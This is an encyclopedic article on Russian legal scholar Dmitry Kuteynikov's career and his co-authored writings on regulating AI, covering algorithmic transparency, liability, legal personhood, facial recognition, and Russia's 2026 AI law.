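# Dmitry Kuteynikov: career and writings on the regulation of artificial intelligence

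## Legal training, university posts and the move from constitutional law to AI

Dmitry Leonidovich Kuteynikov (Дмитрий Леонидович Кутейников) is a Russian legal scholar who writes about how the law should govern artificial intelligence. He taught constitutional law at Kutafin Moscow State Law University, and by October 2023 he was publishing from Tyumen State University in western Siberia. He wrote nearly all of his work on AI with the same three colleagues. It compares European and American rules with Russian ones and proposes what Russian legislators might do.

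His surname is usually spelled Kuteynikov in English, but Kuteinikov is an equally good transliteration. His first name can be spelled Dmitry, Dmitriy or, in his 2023 article, Dmitryi.

### Degree and posts

By September 2019 Kuteynikov was a Candidate of Sciences (Law) and a senior lecturer in Kutafin's department of constitutional and municipal law, according to the author note in Kuteynikov (2019), *The Use of Distributed Ledger and Blockchain Technologies in Popular Votes*. Candidate of Sciences is the first Russian research degree, earned by writing and defending a dissertation. HSE University in Moscow places it at the same level as the PhD in the international classification of education, and notes that holders can rise to associate professor. The Doctor of Sciences, a higher degree, requires a second dissertation.

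In Russian universities, constitutional and municipal law covers the structure of the state, individual rights, elections and local self-government. Kutafin University (МГЮА) lists thirty-six staff in its department for the field, fourteen of them docents. Oleg Kutafin, the constitutional scholar the university is named after, ran the department for more than twenty years until 2008.

Kuteynikov had the same degree and post in June 2020, when he and his colleagues published *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2020), on what people may learn about automated decisions. Between then and 2022 he became a docent in the same department, a rank between senior lecturer and professor that English-language journals usually translate as associate professor. Two works list him with the new title: a journal article, *Key Approaches to the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2022),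 and a monograph, *Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2022). His author page at the Tyumen State University Herald, which published the article, lists the same post and an ORCID number, 0000-0003-1448-3085, which helps to tell his work apart from a namesake's. The page credits him alone with the article, although the article has four authors.

In October 2023 Kuteynikov was affiliated with Tyumen State University. That month he and Osman Izhaev, a regular co-author, published *Analysing Risk-Based Approach in the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* in an HSE quarterly. Risk-based regulation sets stricter legal requirements for systems that could do more harm. A spam filter may face almost no requirements, while the maker of software that screens job applicants may have to prove that the software meets set standards before selling it.

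Kuteynikov's author notes do not include the name of his law school or the title, year or place of his dissertation. His posts since October 2023 have not been established.

### Blockchain and the secret ballot

Kuteynikov's 2019 article on blockchain, which he wrote alone, connects technology to elections, a standard subject for a constitutional lawyer. In it he surveyed attempts around the world to run elections and other popular votes on a blockchain, a database kept as a chain of linked blocks of records. Every participant holds a copy, so nobody can quietly change an old entry on a single central server. Enthusiasts hoped this would let citizens check a vote without trusting the officials who ran it, and some even predicted the end of state power.

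One of his detailed examples is Agora, a Swiss project that made a parallel count at 280 polling stations during Sierra Leone's 2018 presidential election. Agora was an accredited observer and had no part in the official procedure. In its system, administrators first enter settings such as the list of candidates, the voter rolls and the opening and closing times. Voters identify themselves and send encrypted ballots to the ledger. A series of programs then re-encrypts the ballots many times and produces a new, anonymous list. Several computers in the network jointly decrypt that list, the votes are counted, and outside auditors check the cryptographic proofs. The system also stores a running record of its state in the Bitcoin blockchain, because so many computers maintain Bitcoin that tampering with it is very hard.

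Kuteynikov judged that this combination could be used for many kinds of votes, including national elections. He also saw a problem in administrators remaining involved at every stage, because the technology is meant to work without a central authority. He describes one computer in the network as able to match encrypted ballots with real voters, and explains this feature as a matter of transparency. It is a serious weakness for a secret ballot, because secrecy then depends on whoever controls that computer.

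He was more critical of Votewatcher, an American system that scans paper ballots printed with QR codes and stores the results in two separate blockchains. He argued that the state would still have to identify the voters, so in theory somebody could trace a ballot to a person and break the secrecy of the vote. People also still processed the ballots and loaded the data, so the result might not be objective.

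These objections come from election law, and they are more convincing than the article's optimism. The trials Kuteynikov described were mostly small. About 144 military and overseas voters from 30 countries used the Voatz phone app in a West Virginia election, and 250 delegates used Votewatcher in a Libertarian Party vote in Texas. He also took much of his technical description from the projects' own websites and statements, so the article is a fair guide to what the designers intended but is less reliable on how their systems would withstand an attack or a disputed result.

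### The grant and the first work on AI

In the same month, September 2019, Kuteynikov published his first article on AI, *Regulating Human Interaction with Autonomous Technical Devices*, with Izhaev, Valerian Lebedev and Sergey Zenin. The Russian Foundation for Basic Research (RFBR), a state body, funded it under grant 18-29-16193. The grant was for theoretical work on legal models of human interaction with cyber-physical, cyber-biological and artificial cognitive systems, and it also supported the 2020 article and the 2022 monograph.

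The grant's title names three kinds of system. The authors define a cyber-physical system as one that joins physical objects, software and communication networks. A cyber-biological system has a living element in place of the physical object. "Artificial cognitive system" is their term for AI, an algorithm that perceives its surroundings, analyses what it perceives and makes rational decisions with some degree of autonomy. They consider a device autonomous only when an artificial cognitive system controls it.

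They started from the usual legal view that a machine is an object, like a house or a patent, and does not act. But a driverless car chooses between alternatives in traffic nobody can fully predict, and its choices affect other people's lives. The authors concluded that such devices differ in kind from the traditional objects of law, because they can perform legally significant actions independently of anyone's will.

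They then looked at what legislators had done so far. Some rules covered a technology, such as AI or big data. Others covered a product, such as drones, or the use of technology in a sensitive field, such as medicine. Germany and California had passed laws on autonomous vehicles, and Russia was drafting bills on vehicle trials and on "experimental legal regimes", which would relax existing rules so that companies could test new technology. The authors granted that this approach lets a state write rules for experiments quickly. But they objected that technologies keep changing and that one product often combines hardware, several layers of software and AI, so rules divided by technology or sector would never be stable.

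Kuteynikov and colleagues instead proposed organizing the law by the relation between the person and the machine, with a separate legal regime for each of three types of relation.

*Interconnection* covers devices that remain under human control, or whose actions have no legal significance. The authors' examples are a robot vacuum cleaner and cars at levels 1 to 3 of the SAE scale of driving automation, which ends at level 5. Existing law already treats such devices as objects, and the authors thought it needed only additions. They proposed that a competent authority should license trials, and that makers and users should carry liability insurance, for which California's law set a minimum of 5 million dollars. The law should also regulate the data that devices collect about their owners and surroundings. Finally, people should be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine, and here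 the authors cited Google Duplex, a voice assistant that was already phoning restaurants to book tables in 43 American states.

*Coexistence* begins when a device takes legally significant actions by itself. A car at level 4 or 5 can do so within a marked territory or a defined task, and it takes part in legal relations without being a legal person. A device with much wider powers, such as a robot manager or an autonomous enterprise, might become an agent, a legal entity or a special "digital subject" if a state chose that model. At the extreme, the authors imagined machines with full free will, which would have a status close to a human's and could defend their own rights, though perhaps they would have no political rights.

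They use *merger* for implants and prostheses, including ones that may contain AI. These devices become part of a person's body and are entirely subject to that person's will.

Some cases do not fit the scheme neatly. The authors wrote that a robot vacuum cleaner's actions have no legal consequences, but one that knocks over a bucket and floods the flat below will produce a claim for damages. A level 3 car drives itself until it calls on the driver to take over, so it is hard to maintain that a human makes the final decision throughout. The new categories also change liability less than they seem to. For cars at levels 4 and 5, and even for robot managers, the authors leave liability with the parties traditionally held liable, such as the owner, the manufacturer or the operator. Only the machine with free will would depart from this approach, and no such machine was in prospect in 2019.

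In 2023 Kuteynikov and Izhaev still wanted legal requirements to vary with a machine's autonomy, but now also with its level of risk and the stage of its life cycle.

### The co-authors and the Tyumen connection

Osman Izhaev, also a Candidate of Sciences (Law), has worked with Kuteynikov longer than any other colleague. In 2019 and 2020 he was a consultant in the legal department of the Moscow City Election Commission, so two of the four authors had a professional interest in elections when they began to write about AI. By 2022 he was deputy director of Kutafin's Institute of Business Law, and in October 2023 he was a senior researcher at Tyumen State University.

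Valerian Lebedev is the senior member of the group, a Doctor of Sciences and a professor in Kuteynikov's department at Kutafin. He held that post from at least 2015, when he wrote on human and civil rights as an element of Russian constitutionalism for the journal Конституционное и муниципальное право (Constitutional and Municipal Law), until at least 2022.

In 2019 and 2020, Sergey Zenin, another Candidate of Sciences (Law), directed the Research Institute at Kutafin and was a docent in the same department as Kuteynikov and Lebedev. At the same time, he was a leading researcher at South Ural State University. By 2022 he had moved to Tyumen State University as a vice-rector and director of its Institute of State and Law.

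The 2022 monograph was published in Tyumen under the name of Zenin's institute, while the other three authors still worked at Kutafin. By October 2023, Kuteynikov and Izhaev were at Tyumen State University too. Neither man gives a reason for the move in his author notes, and the order of events is not enough to establish one.

The table lists the works that mark these steps. Institutions where at least one of the authors worked published most of them. Kutafin University publishes both *Lex Russica* and *Actual Problems of Russian Law*, and Zenin was at Tyumen by the time the monograph appeared there. This is common in Russian legal scholarship, but it means the list alone gives little indication of the work's wider reach.

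| Year | Original title | Subject | Journal or publisher | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Особенности применения технологий распределенных реестров и цепочек блоков (блокчейн) в народных голосованиях | Blockchain in elections and other popular votes | *Actual Problems of Russian Law*, no. 9 | None |
| 2019 | Регулирование взаимодействия человека с автономными техническими средствами | Legal regimes for autonomous devices | *Lex Russica*, no. 9 | Izhaev, Lebedev, Zenin |
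| 2020 | Алгоритмическая прозрачность и подотчетность | Explanation of automated decisions | *Lex Russica*, vol. 73, no. 6 | Izhaev, Zenin, Lebedev |
| 2022 | Ключевые подходы к правовому регулированию использования систем искусственного интеллекта | Approaches to AI regulation | *Tyumen State University Herald. Social, Economic, and Law Research*, vol. 8, no. 1 | Izhaev, Zenin, Lebedev |
| 2022 | Искусственный интеллект и право | Monograph on AI and law | Tyumen State University | Izhaev, Zenin, Lebedev |
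| 2023 | Analysing Risk-Based Approach in the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act | The EU's draft AI law | *Legal Issues in the Digital Age*, vol. 4, no. 3 | Izhaev |

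## 2020: what a person may learn about an algorithm's decision

In June 2020 Kuteynikov, Izhaev, Zenin and Lebedev turned from the legal status of machines to the more practical question of what a bank, employer or public office must tell someone when it uses software to make a decision about them. Their article in *Lex Russica* compares the European and American answers and argues that Russia should follow the European one.

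### The black box and the right of appeal

Kuteynikov and colleagues start from the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can reconstruct with much certainty how some algorithms reached a particular decision. This becomes a legal matter when the decision has legal effect, or when an official bases a decision on it. A person who cannot find out why a decision went against them cannot judge whether it was sound or fair. Kuteynikov and colleagues argue that such a person has in practice lost the right of appeal, even though they may still formally have it.

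One of their examples is a program that judges in some American states used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. They write that an independent check found that it rated the risk almost twice as high for dark-skinned defendants. The company that developed the program would not disclose how it assigned the ratings.

In that case, the obstacle was the company's refusal to disclose its formula. A court can order a company to disclose a formula, but that would not explain a model that nobody understands. The article calls both situations a "black box", which makes its main proposal less clear.

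### "Meaningful information" under the GDPR

The relevant EU law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. It places duties on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person concerned, and Article 14 when the data come from elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person request information about the processing. Under all three, the controller must disclose that it uses automated decision-making, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person.

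These articles refer to Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

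Scholars disagreed about what "meaningful information" meant. Kuteynikov and colleagues say that Malgieri and Comandé, as well as Selbst and Powles, read it broadly, so that the controller must disclose the full logic of the decision, including technical details. They say that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, among others, read it narrowly, so that a general description of how the algorithm works, given before any decision, is enough.

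Two arguments supported the narrow reading. The GDPR does not specify what information the controller must provide, and Article 22 covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means. A company could therefore have an employee approve every result as a formality and claim that the article did not apply. An EU working party on data protection had rejected this tactic, but most member states had not adopted the broad reading in their national laws. The authors concluded that the text, read literally, does not oblige controllers to disclose detailed technical information. They expected later practice to settle the question.

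Kuteynikov and his colleagues also drew on a 2019 study for the European Parliament, which found that disclosing a whole algorithm takes a lot of resources and does little to explain an individual decision. The study recommended explaining the decision itself, for example by analysing the input data and identifying which variables determined the result. They describe the European approach similarly, saying that the code can be disclosed only where there is a real need and no other way to explain the decision.

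### The American patchwork

The United States had no general federal law on algorithmic transparency. The authors used two maxims to contrast Europe, where whatever the law does not expressly permit is forbidden, with America, where whatever it does not expressly forbid is permitted. Americans who objected to an automated decision therefore had to rely on separate anti-discrimination laws, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to state their reasons for an adverse decision. Legislators wrote such laws with human decision-makers in mind, and the authors thought the laws gave incomplete protection against software.

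The Algorithmic Accountability bill, introduced in Congress in 2019, would have required certain companies to assess their automated systems for accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. The companies would also have had to give a regulator a detailed description of each system's design, training, data and purpose. Kuteynikov and his co-authors objected that it was unclear what "detailed" meant, and that companies could choose whether to publish their assessment results. The bill failed, as Kuteynikov and colleagues record in their 2022 monograph.

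The article undervalues the older laws. An impact assessment may help a regulator find a biased system, but it does not tell a borrower why a bank turned them down. A duty to state reasons requires the bank to explain, even if software did not make the decision alone. The monograph gives existing laws more credit and describes how the Federal Trade Commission applies them to AI. It cites RealPage, which used AI to match prospective tenants with criminal records and paid a $3 million penalty for failing to take reasonable steps to make its information accurate.

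### Article 16 of the Russian Personal Data Law

Russian policy documents already named opaque algorithms as a problem, but the authors found few binding rules. The closest was Article 16 of the Personal Data Law of 2006. It prohibits decisions with legal consequences that rest solely on automated processing of personal data, unless the person consents in writing or a federal law provides for such a decision. Any federal law can therefore add a new exception.

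An organisation that uses an exception must explain the *poryadok* (порядок), or procedure, by which it makes the decision and the possible legal consequences, and it must let the person object. The authors take *poryadok* to mean the steps of the process, not the grounds for a particular result. On this reading, the right to object is almost useless because people do not know what they are objecting to.

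The authors found three faults in the statutory term "automated processing of personal data". It describes an activity rather than the technology that needs regulating. It leaves out non-personal data, which these systems also analyse. Finally, "processing" does not imply a final decision, so readers may assume that a human makes the decision. The authors proposed the term "automated decision-making system" instead.

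The point about other data is the strongest, since a lender's program might weigh regional unemployment as well as the applicant's income. The other two points are mostly about wording. Article 16 already refers to decisions, and Article 22 of the GDPR, part of the model the authors recommend, also uses the phrase "automated processing". They wrote that their preferred term had proved effective abroad, but the American measures they cite for it were still bills.

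A new term would also leave the word "solely" in place, so a Russian bank could still have an employee sign every refusal and argue that Article 16 did not apply. A California bill that the authors describe would have avoided this problem by also covering systems that only help a person decide, but the state's legislators rejected it.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan online and consents in writing to an automated decision. The program refuses her because her credit history wrongly includes two missed payments by someone with the same name.

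The authors read Article 16 as requiring the bank to tell her roughly that a program calculates a score from her application and credit history, that a score below a set threshold leads to refusal, and that she may object. The same is true of every other applicant, so she can tell the bank that she disagrees, but she has no reason to suspect a mix-up over missed payments.

Under the proposal, the bank would also have to explain what caused the decision in her case. It might say that the two missed payments took her below the threshold and that she would have received the loan without them. She could then prove that the debts were not hers. The bank would not normally have to give her the program's code. This comparison covers only Article 16, and other Russian lending rules may give her further rights.

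The proposal does not settle how much the bank must disclose. It calls for information that is both exhaustive and accessible, which is hard to achieve if a score depends on hundreds of variables.

### Explaining a decision without opening the black box

The authors maintain that a person can learn the logic of a decision without anyone opening the "black box". In the monograph they replace "black box" with "program code", which makes the claim easier to defend. The bank can run the woman's application again without the missed payments. If the program now approves the loan, the bank has a useful explanation without anyone having read the code.

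This kind of test shows that the missed payments mattered, but not why the program gives them so much weight. A higher income or a smaller loan might also have changed the result, and the bank can choose which factors to mention. It could omit an awkward one, such as a home address that stands in for ethnic origin. Elvira Talapina (2025), in *Transparency of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, adds that even a system's designers cannot always trace how it reached a result.

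The claim therefore holds for giving many explanations, but not for checking whether they are true. The borrower cannot run the tests herself, so someone independent of the bank needs access to the system. The 2020 proposal for Russia does not give anyone this task.

### The EU court's two rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) supplied the practice that the authors were waiting for in two cases about credit scores. One, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her what her score was and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors or their weights. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

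The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank generally would not have the information. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22.

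The ruling weakens the argument that a decision falls outside the GDPR if a human signs it, at least where an outside agency supplies the score. It does not weaken that argument if the reviewer really does weigh other evidence.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with the explanation itself. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her uncreditworthy. The company behind the assessment told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the result.

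The CJEU found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. The controller must meet it even if the system is complex. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different data would have changed the result.

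It also required a company that believes the information contains trade secrets to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule. The paper's proposal lacked this independent check, which lets an official examine the protected material even if the borrower cannot.

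Kuteynikov and colleagues were right that the GDPR does not require companies to give people the full algorithm. But the CJEU rejected the narrow reading, under which a general description in advance would be enough. It found that the GDPR already required something close to what Kuteynikov and colleagues wanted Russia to introduce. In the monograph, they had argued that the GDPR was the wrong law for regulating algorithmic transparency and that a separate EU act would resolve the problem, but the GDPR proved sufficient for these two women.

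The 2025 ruling also casts doubt on the paper's sharp distinction between procedure and logic. The CJEU noted that the Czech version of the GDPR uses a word for "procedure" where the English has "logic", and it treated the two as complementary. A Russian court could read *poryadok* in Article 16 just as broadly, though the ruling does not bind it.

### Russian rules and opinion since 2020

The monograph describes Article 16 in the same terms as the 2020 article, so the authors evidently saw no improvement by 2022. Parliament has since amended other parts of the law. For example, the edition of 24 June 2025 in the legal database КонсультантПлюс includes newer rules on biometric data and on sending data abroad. Whether Article 16 itself has changed is unconfirmed.

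The monograph also considers Russia's 2021 code of ethics for AI, which companies join voluntarily. The code calls for transparency and for humans to be able to cancel significant decisions where reasonable. The authors thought it very risky for the state to rely on self-regulation alone when constitutional rights were at stake, and they again recommended widening people's rights to information under the Personal Data Law.

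Since October 2023, Russian law has required online services that use recommendation algorithms to tell their users so and to publish the rules by which the algorithms work. Users can learn in general how a service selects what to show them. These requirements do not entitle someone who is refused a loan to know the bank's reasons.

Talapina, a legal scholar at the Institute of State and Law in Moscow, argues that publication alone may achieve little, because a company can formally comply by giving people more information than they can absorb. She says people must both know and understand what concerns them. Drawing on other Russian researchers, she distinguishes explaining how a system works from explaining a particular result, and information given before a decision from information given after it. The refused borrower needs an explanation of her own result after the decision.

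Talapina goes further than Kuteynikov and colleagues: she considers existing private and public law unable to solve the problem and calls for fundamentally new regulation of AI that includes transparency requirements. The European rulings suggest that the borrower could already be helped by a more modest change, in which the Personal Data Law gave a clear right to the reasons for a decision and an authority was able to check them.

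## 2021–2022: comparing foreign models and proposing rules for Russia

In 2021 Kuteynikov, Izhaev, Lebedev and Zenin moved from single automated decisions to the wider question of what kind of AI law Russia should have. They began with an English-language comparison of the European Union, the United States and China, which a Venezuelan political science journal published in January 2022. Their 2022 monograph, *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, repeats the comparison, adds Russia, and gives their fullest answers on whether an AI system can be a legal person and who should pay when one causes harm.

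### Three foreign models and the Russian one

The European Commission proposed a single law covering all sectors, with requirements that depend on risk. Kuteynikov and his colleagues saw this broad scope as the main advantage, because the law would protect people's rights wherever they encountered AI. They feared that too many requirements would slow the industry and leave people worse off, at least economically. Companies would still have to comply with the GDPR and might face double regulation. Kuteynikov and his colleagues gave no figures for these effects.

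The United States had no such law. Members of the 2017–2018 Congress introduced 50 bills that mentioned AI, and members of the next Congress introduced 175. Only seven became law, on subjects including the budget, research centres, defence and foreign relations. These counts are a rough measure of interest, since a budget bill with one line on AI counts as much as a bill entirely about AI. Kuteynikov and his co-authors thought the gaps were deliberate, because American legislators regulate case by case, as problems appear. This approach makes it cheap to enter the market, but many people may be harmed before agencies and courts work out how to prevent it.

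Kuteynikov and colleagues cite a case that shows how severe American regulators can be after a violation. Everalbum, a photo storage company, told its users in July 2018 that it would apply facial recognition only with their consent. According to the Federal Trade Commission, it left the function on by default for almost everyone until April 2019 and used facial data from their photos to build a recognition service for businesses. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the data it had taken without consent and any recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Kuteynikov and colleagues expected the whole industry to take note, because a developer who trains a model on improperly obtained data may have to delete the model as well.

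China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kuteynikov and his co-authors thought central control let China introduce new technology faster than the EU or the US, citing driverless cars on marked public roads and automated internet courts. The drawback was that the state had almost unlimited power to intervene in companies and watch its citizens, with no independent courts to protect privacy. The system is only partly centrally planned, since private companies and local authorities do most of the work. China was also already writing binding rules, including a law on predictive algorithms due to take effect in March 2022, which the monograph mentions in a single sentence.

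Russia had a national AI strategy from 2019, a government policy paper on AI regulation from 2020, and a law on experimental legal regimes, which was being drafted in 2019 and had been in force since 2021. Kuteynikov and his co-authors described this as a policy of "non-interference" that would last until at least 2025. Companies would experiment first, and parliament would write general rules from the results. They criticised the 2020 paper for naming opaque algorithms as a problem but setting no task to address them. More than 70 applicants had applied to run experiments, but only three proposals had received a favourable opinion, one for Yandex's driverless cars and two for drones.

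### What the factory acts have to do with AI

Kuteynikov and colleagues open the monograph with a history of industrial revolutions, in which the law protected people from new technology only after a long delay. In early English factories children worked 14 to 16 hours a day, and sometimes 18. In 1799 Parliament responded to workers' protests by banning their unions. It began to protect workers in 1802, with an act on the health and morals of apprentices, and extended that protection in factory acts up to 1850.

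Germany followed a similar course. Union membership rose from about 25,000 in 1875 to 47,000 by 1877–1878. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who feared revolution, introduced insurance against sickness in 1883, accidents in 1884, and disability and old age in 1889. The authors conclude that earlier legislation could have softened most of the harm.

Their examples also suggest that English law was slow to help workers as much because of who held power as because legislators failed to keep up. Parliament acted quickly when employers stood to benefit. In 1795, when factory owners needed mobile labour, it removed an old rule that let parishes expel newcomers, and it was also quick to ban unions. The authors note that employers had political power on their side, but they do not ask whether the same might be true of technology companies.

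### Defining AI by what it does

The 2019 national strategy defines AI as a set of technologies that imitate human cognitive functions and achieve results at least comparable with a person's. Kuteynikov and colleagues thought likeness to humans was a poor test because the human mind is so little understood. They preferred to define AI as a system that acts rationally, an idea they took from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Such a system chooses the action likely to bring the best result for its task. Rationality in this sense is measurable. For example, a driverless car is rational if it takes its passenger from one place to another in a way that the passenger and other road users find acceptable.

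The authors recommended that a statute define artificial intelligence by its ability to learn and its autonomy in particular circumstances. Officials would list the programming techniques in a separate register, which they could update without a new law.

The register is a practical idea, but limiting it to systems that learn could leave a large gap. A benefits program that follows fixed, handwritten rules does not learn, yet it can wrongly refuse thousands of people. The EU's draft covered such systems.

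### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties. Humans have it because they are human. Everything else that has it, from companies to certain rivers, ships and sacred texts, has it because a legislator or court found this useful. Kuteynikov and colleagues therefore asked what anyone would gain from granting it to AI, and thought it pointless to ask whether AI *can* be a person.

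They found that treating software as a legal person would bring no gain in copyright. In one of two Chinese cases they discuss, Tencent had published a financial report written with its Dreamwriter software, and another company copied it. The court protected the report because Tencent's staff had chosen the data, template and style. In the other, a Beijing court refused to treat a law firm's computer-generated report as a copyrighted work, but gave the firm some rights in it as the paying user. Both courts gave rights to a human or a company without needing to treat the software as a person.

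Delegating decisions to an AI system raised a different problem. If an owner lets a system manage a flat, it might sell the flat because market data favour a sale over renting. If the system counts only as a tool, its acts are the owner's acts, and the sale is valid even though the owner never wanted it. The authors thought this risk would put people off using such systems.

They proposed that an owner could register an AI system as an agent, with a public list of its powers, much like a company's charter. The agent would always act for a person or an organisation and would have no interests of its own. A transaction outside its listed powers would be void, at least in the early years. If the register allowed this system only to rent out the flat, a sale would be void and the owner would keep the flat.

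The buyer would have to check the register before paying and would bear the cost of any mistake. The scheme also probably doesn't need personhood, because a public limit on what the system may do protects the owner, and a legislator could set the same limit for a tool. Separate assets would be a better reason for personhood. The authors borrow this idea from the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage and that capped the master's liability. But they also write that an owner should answer for the system's decisions with personal property, which removes most of the reason for a separate fund.

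They name only foreign scholars in this debate, but they attribute to both Russian and foreign writers the view that the law may give any object, including a robot, some personhood if a practical need arises. They replied that the need had not yet arisen, and they expected it in the medium or long term, only for some legal relations. They also held that nobody should delegate legally significant decisions to AI until people can find out how it reaches them.

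### Who pays when the dam opens

The authors test their ideas on liability with an imagined accident. A power company hands control of its dam to an AI system, which learns from sensors the company installed. One night the system opens the emergency gates and floods thousands of homes. Investigators cannot tell whether the cause was a software error, bad training, a faulty sensor, an unforeseen combination of readings or outside interference.

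Kuteynikov and colleagues rejected fault as the basis for liability because the householders would probably get nothing if only a party at fault had to pay. They also rejected liability for another's acts, the rule that makes a parent pay for harm done by a child, because it would require the AI system to have some personhood. They chose strict liability, under which a party that the law names in advance must pay whether or not it was at fault.

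Russian law already has two such rules. Under Article 1079 of the Civil Code, the owner of a "source of increased danger" pays for the harm it causes unless the harm came from an overwhelming outside force or the victim's own intent. Under Article 1095, the seller or manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product. So the power company would have to compensate the householders, unless it could prove a defect and pass the liability to the manufacturer.

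The authors conclude from this that Russia applies strict liability to harm from AI systems. This conclusion is too broad because the definition they quote limits sources of increased danger to physical objects. It covers a driverless car or a surgical robot, but not a program that wrongly ruins someone's credit rating.

They also thought it unfair to put the burden on owners, who often just set a goal and have little influence over how the system works. From a European Commission expert report, they adopted the principle that strict liability should fall on whoever has the most control over the system. This would usually be the operator, meaning the business that maintains the system's software, data and technical condition.

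If an outside software firm maintained and updated the dam's AI system, the householders would claim from the power company under the existing rule, but probably from the software firm under the authors' rule. But the power company chose the sensors and decided to let the system control the gates, so each company could argue that the other had more control. Control is easier to prove than the cause of the flood, because contracts and access records show who could change what, but the existing rule spares the victims this dispute. The householders would be safer if they could claim from either company and leave the two to divide the bill, though the authors do not suggest this.

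The Russian scholar V. A. Laptev defends the existing arrangement. He would make the owner liable as a general rule and the developer liable for defects, since an owner does not always influence the technical side. Kuteynikov and colleagues reply that it may be extremely hard to find a defect in an AI system after the event. The dam example supports them, because without proof of a defect, the power company pays for a system it may barely understand. The disagreement is fairly narrow, since both sides accept strict liability and differ over who should be liable.

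The authors found some support in a draft programme for testing driverless cars. The draft made the operator liable for harm from failures in routing and dispatching. It made the company's chief executive, the people responsible for the car's condition, or both liable for harm from faulty added equipment or poor technical condition. It is unconfirmed whether the approved programme kept these clauses.

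### Facial recognition in Moscow

*Privacy in the Realm of Artificial Intelligence Systems Application for Remote Biometric Identification*, published in *Lex Russica* in February 2022, examined software that recognises people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Human rights groups had counted such systems in 13 Russian regions, and no specific law governed them. The authors did not want to wait for experiments on this subject.

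A Moscow resident had asked a court to stop the city's police and its information technology department from using facial recognition on her. She relied on the Personal Data Law, which generally requires written consent for using biometric data to identify a person. The Savyolovsky District Court rejected her claim in October 2019, and the Moscow City Court upheld the decision in January 2020. The department's system compared camera images with photographs from the police, but the department did not receive the names. The court reasoned that the department therefore identified nobody, that the images were not biometric personal data, and that the department needed no consent.

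This reasoning is weak because the police know whose photograph they supplied and the department's system finds the matching face, so together they identify the person. Kuteynikov and colleagues do not make this criticism, but they observe that Russian courts had always sided with the state on the question.

They contrast this with a British case in which the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and the force had not checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The British court examined how the police used the system, a question the Moscow court avoided by deciding that the data were not biometric.

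In the article the authors asked for a statute that would define when the state may use facial recognition and keep any limits on rights proportionate. In the monograph they went further and called for a ban until such rules existed. Their list of safeguards resembles one from the human rights groups Setevye Svobody and Agora (no relation to the voting project), but it omits two useful items, zones free of facial recognition and an effective complaints procedure. The groups also wanted independent audits, while the monograph's list includes only regular ones.

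### The recommendations and the law of 2026

In the last part of the monograph the authors divide their proposals for Russia into two groups. They considered these urgent:

- suspend remote biometric identification until there are rules on where and when the state may use it;
- prohibit social rating systems, whether national, local or limited to one area of life;
- create a legal category of anonymous data, free of the restrictions on personal data, so that companies can train AI systems more easily.

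The rest could wait for the period after 2025:

- define AI by learning and autonomy, and keep a register of techniques;
- classify systems by risk, taking into account their technical features, context and autonomy as well as the danger to human rights;
- make whoever has the most control strictly liable for harm;
- require checks on training data, automatic records of how each system operates, published information about it, and regular audits, some of them by a state body;
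- create a registered agent status for AI systems if a need for it arises.

The proposed order is hard to reconcile with their history of the factory acts. If late legislation caused avoidable suffering then, liability and audits should not have had to wait for the results of experiments. The proposed state auditor would provide the independent check missing from their 2020 article. But their proposal to forbid developers to train systems on data about sex, age or ethnicity could backfire, because an auditor needs such data to find out whether a system treats women or minorities worse.

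Early in 2026 the government appeared to be moving towards a risk-based law. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko's office said restrictions would mainly apply to areas where mistakes are most dangerous, such as healthcare, education, the courts and public safety, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). The digital ministry published a bill on 18 March. The law firm Pepeliaev Group notes in *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) that that version covered the whole AI market.

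Parliament passed a much narrower bill on 8 July. The Presidential Council on civil legislation had objected that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code, and the drafters removed the provisions on liability (law firm Denuo, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The president signed the law, and it appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). Its main provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and those on labelling and the government's powers follow on 1 March 2027 (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026).

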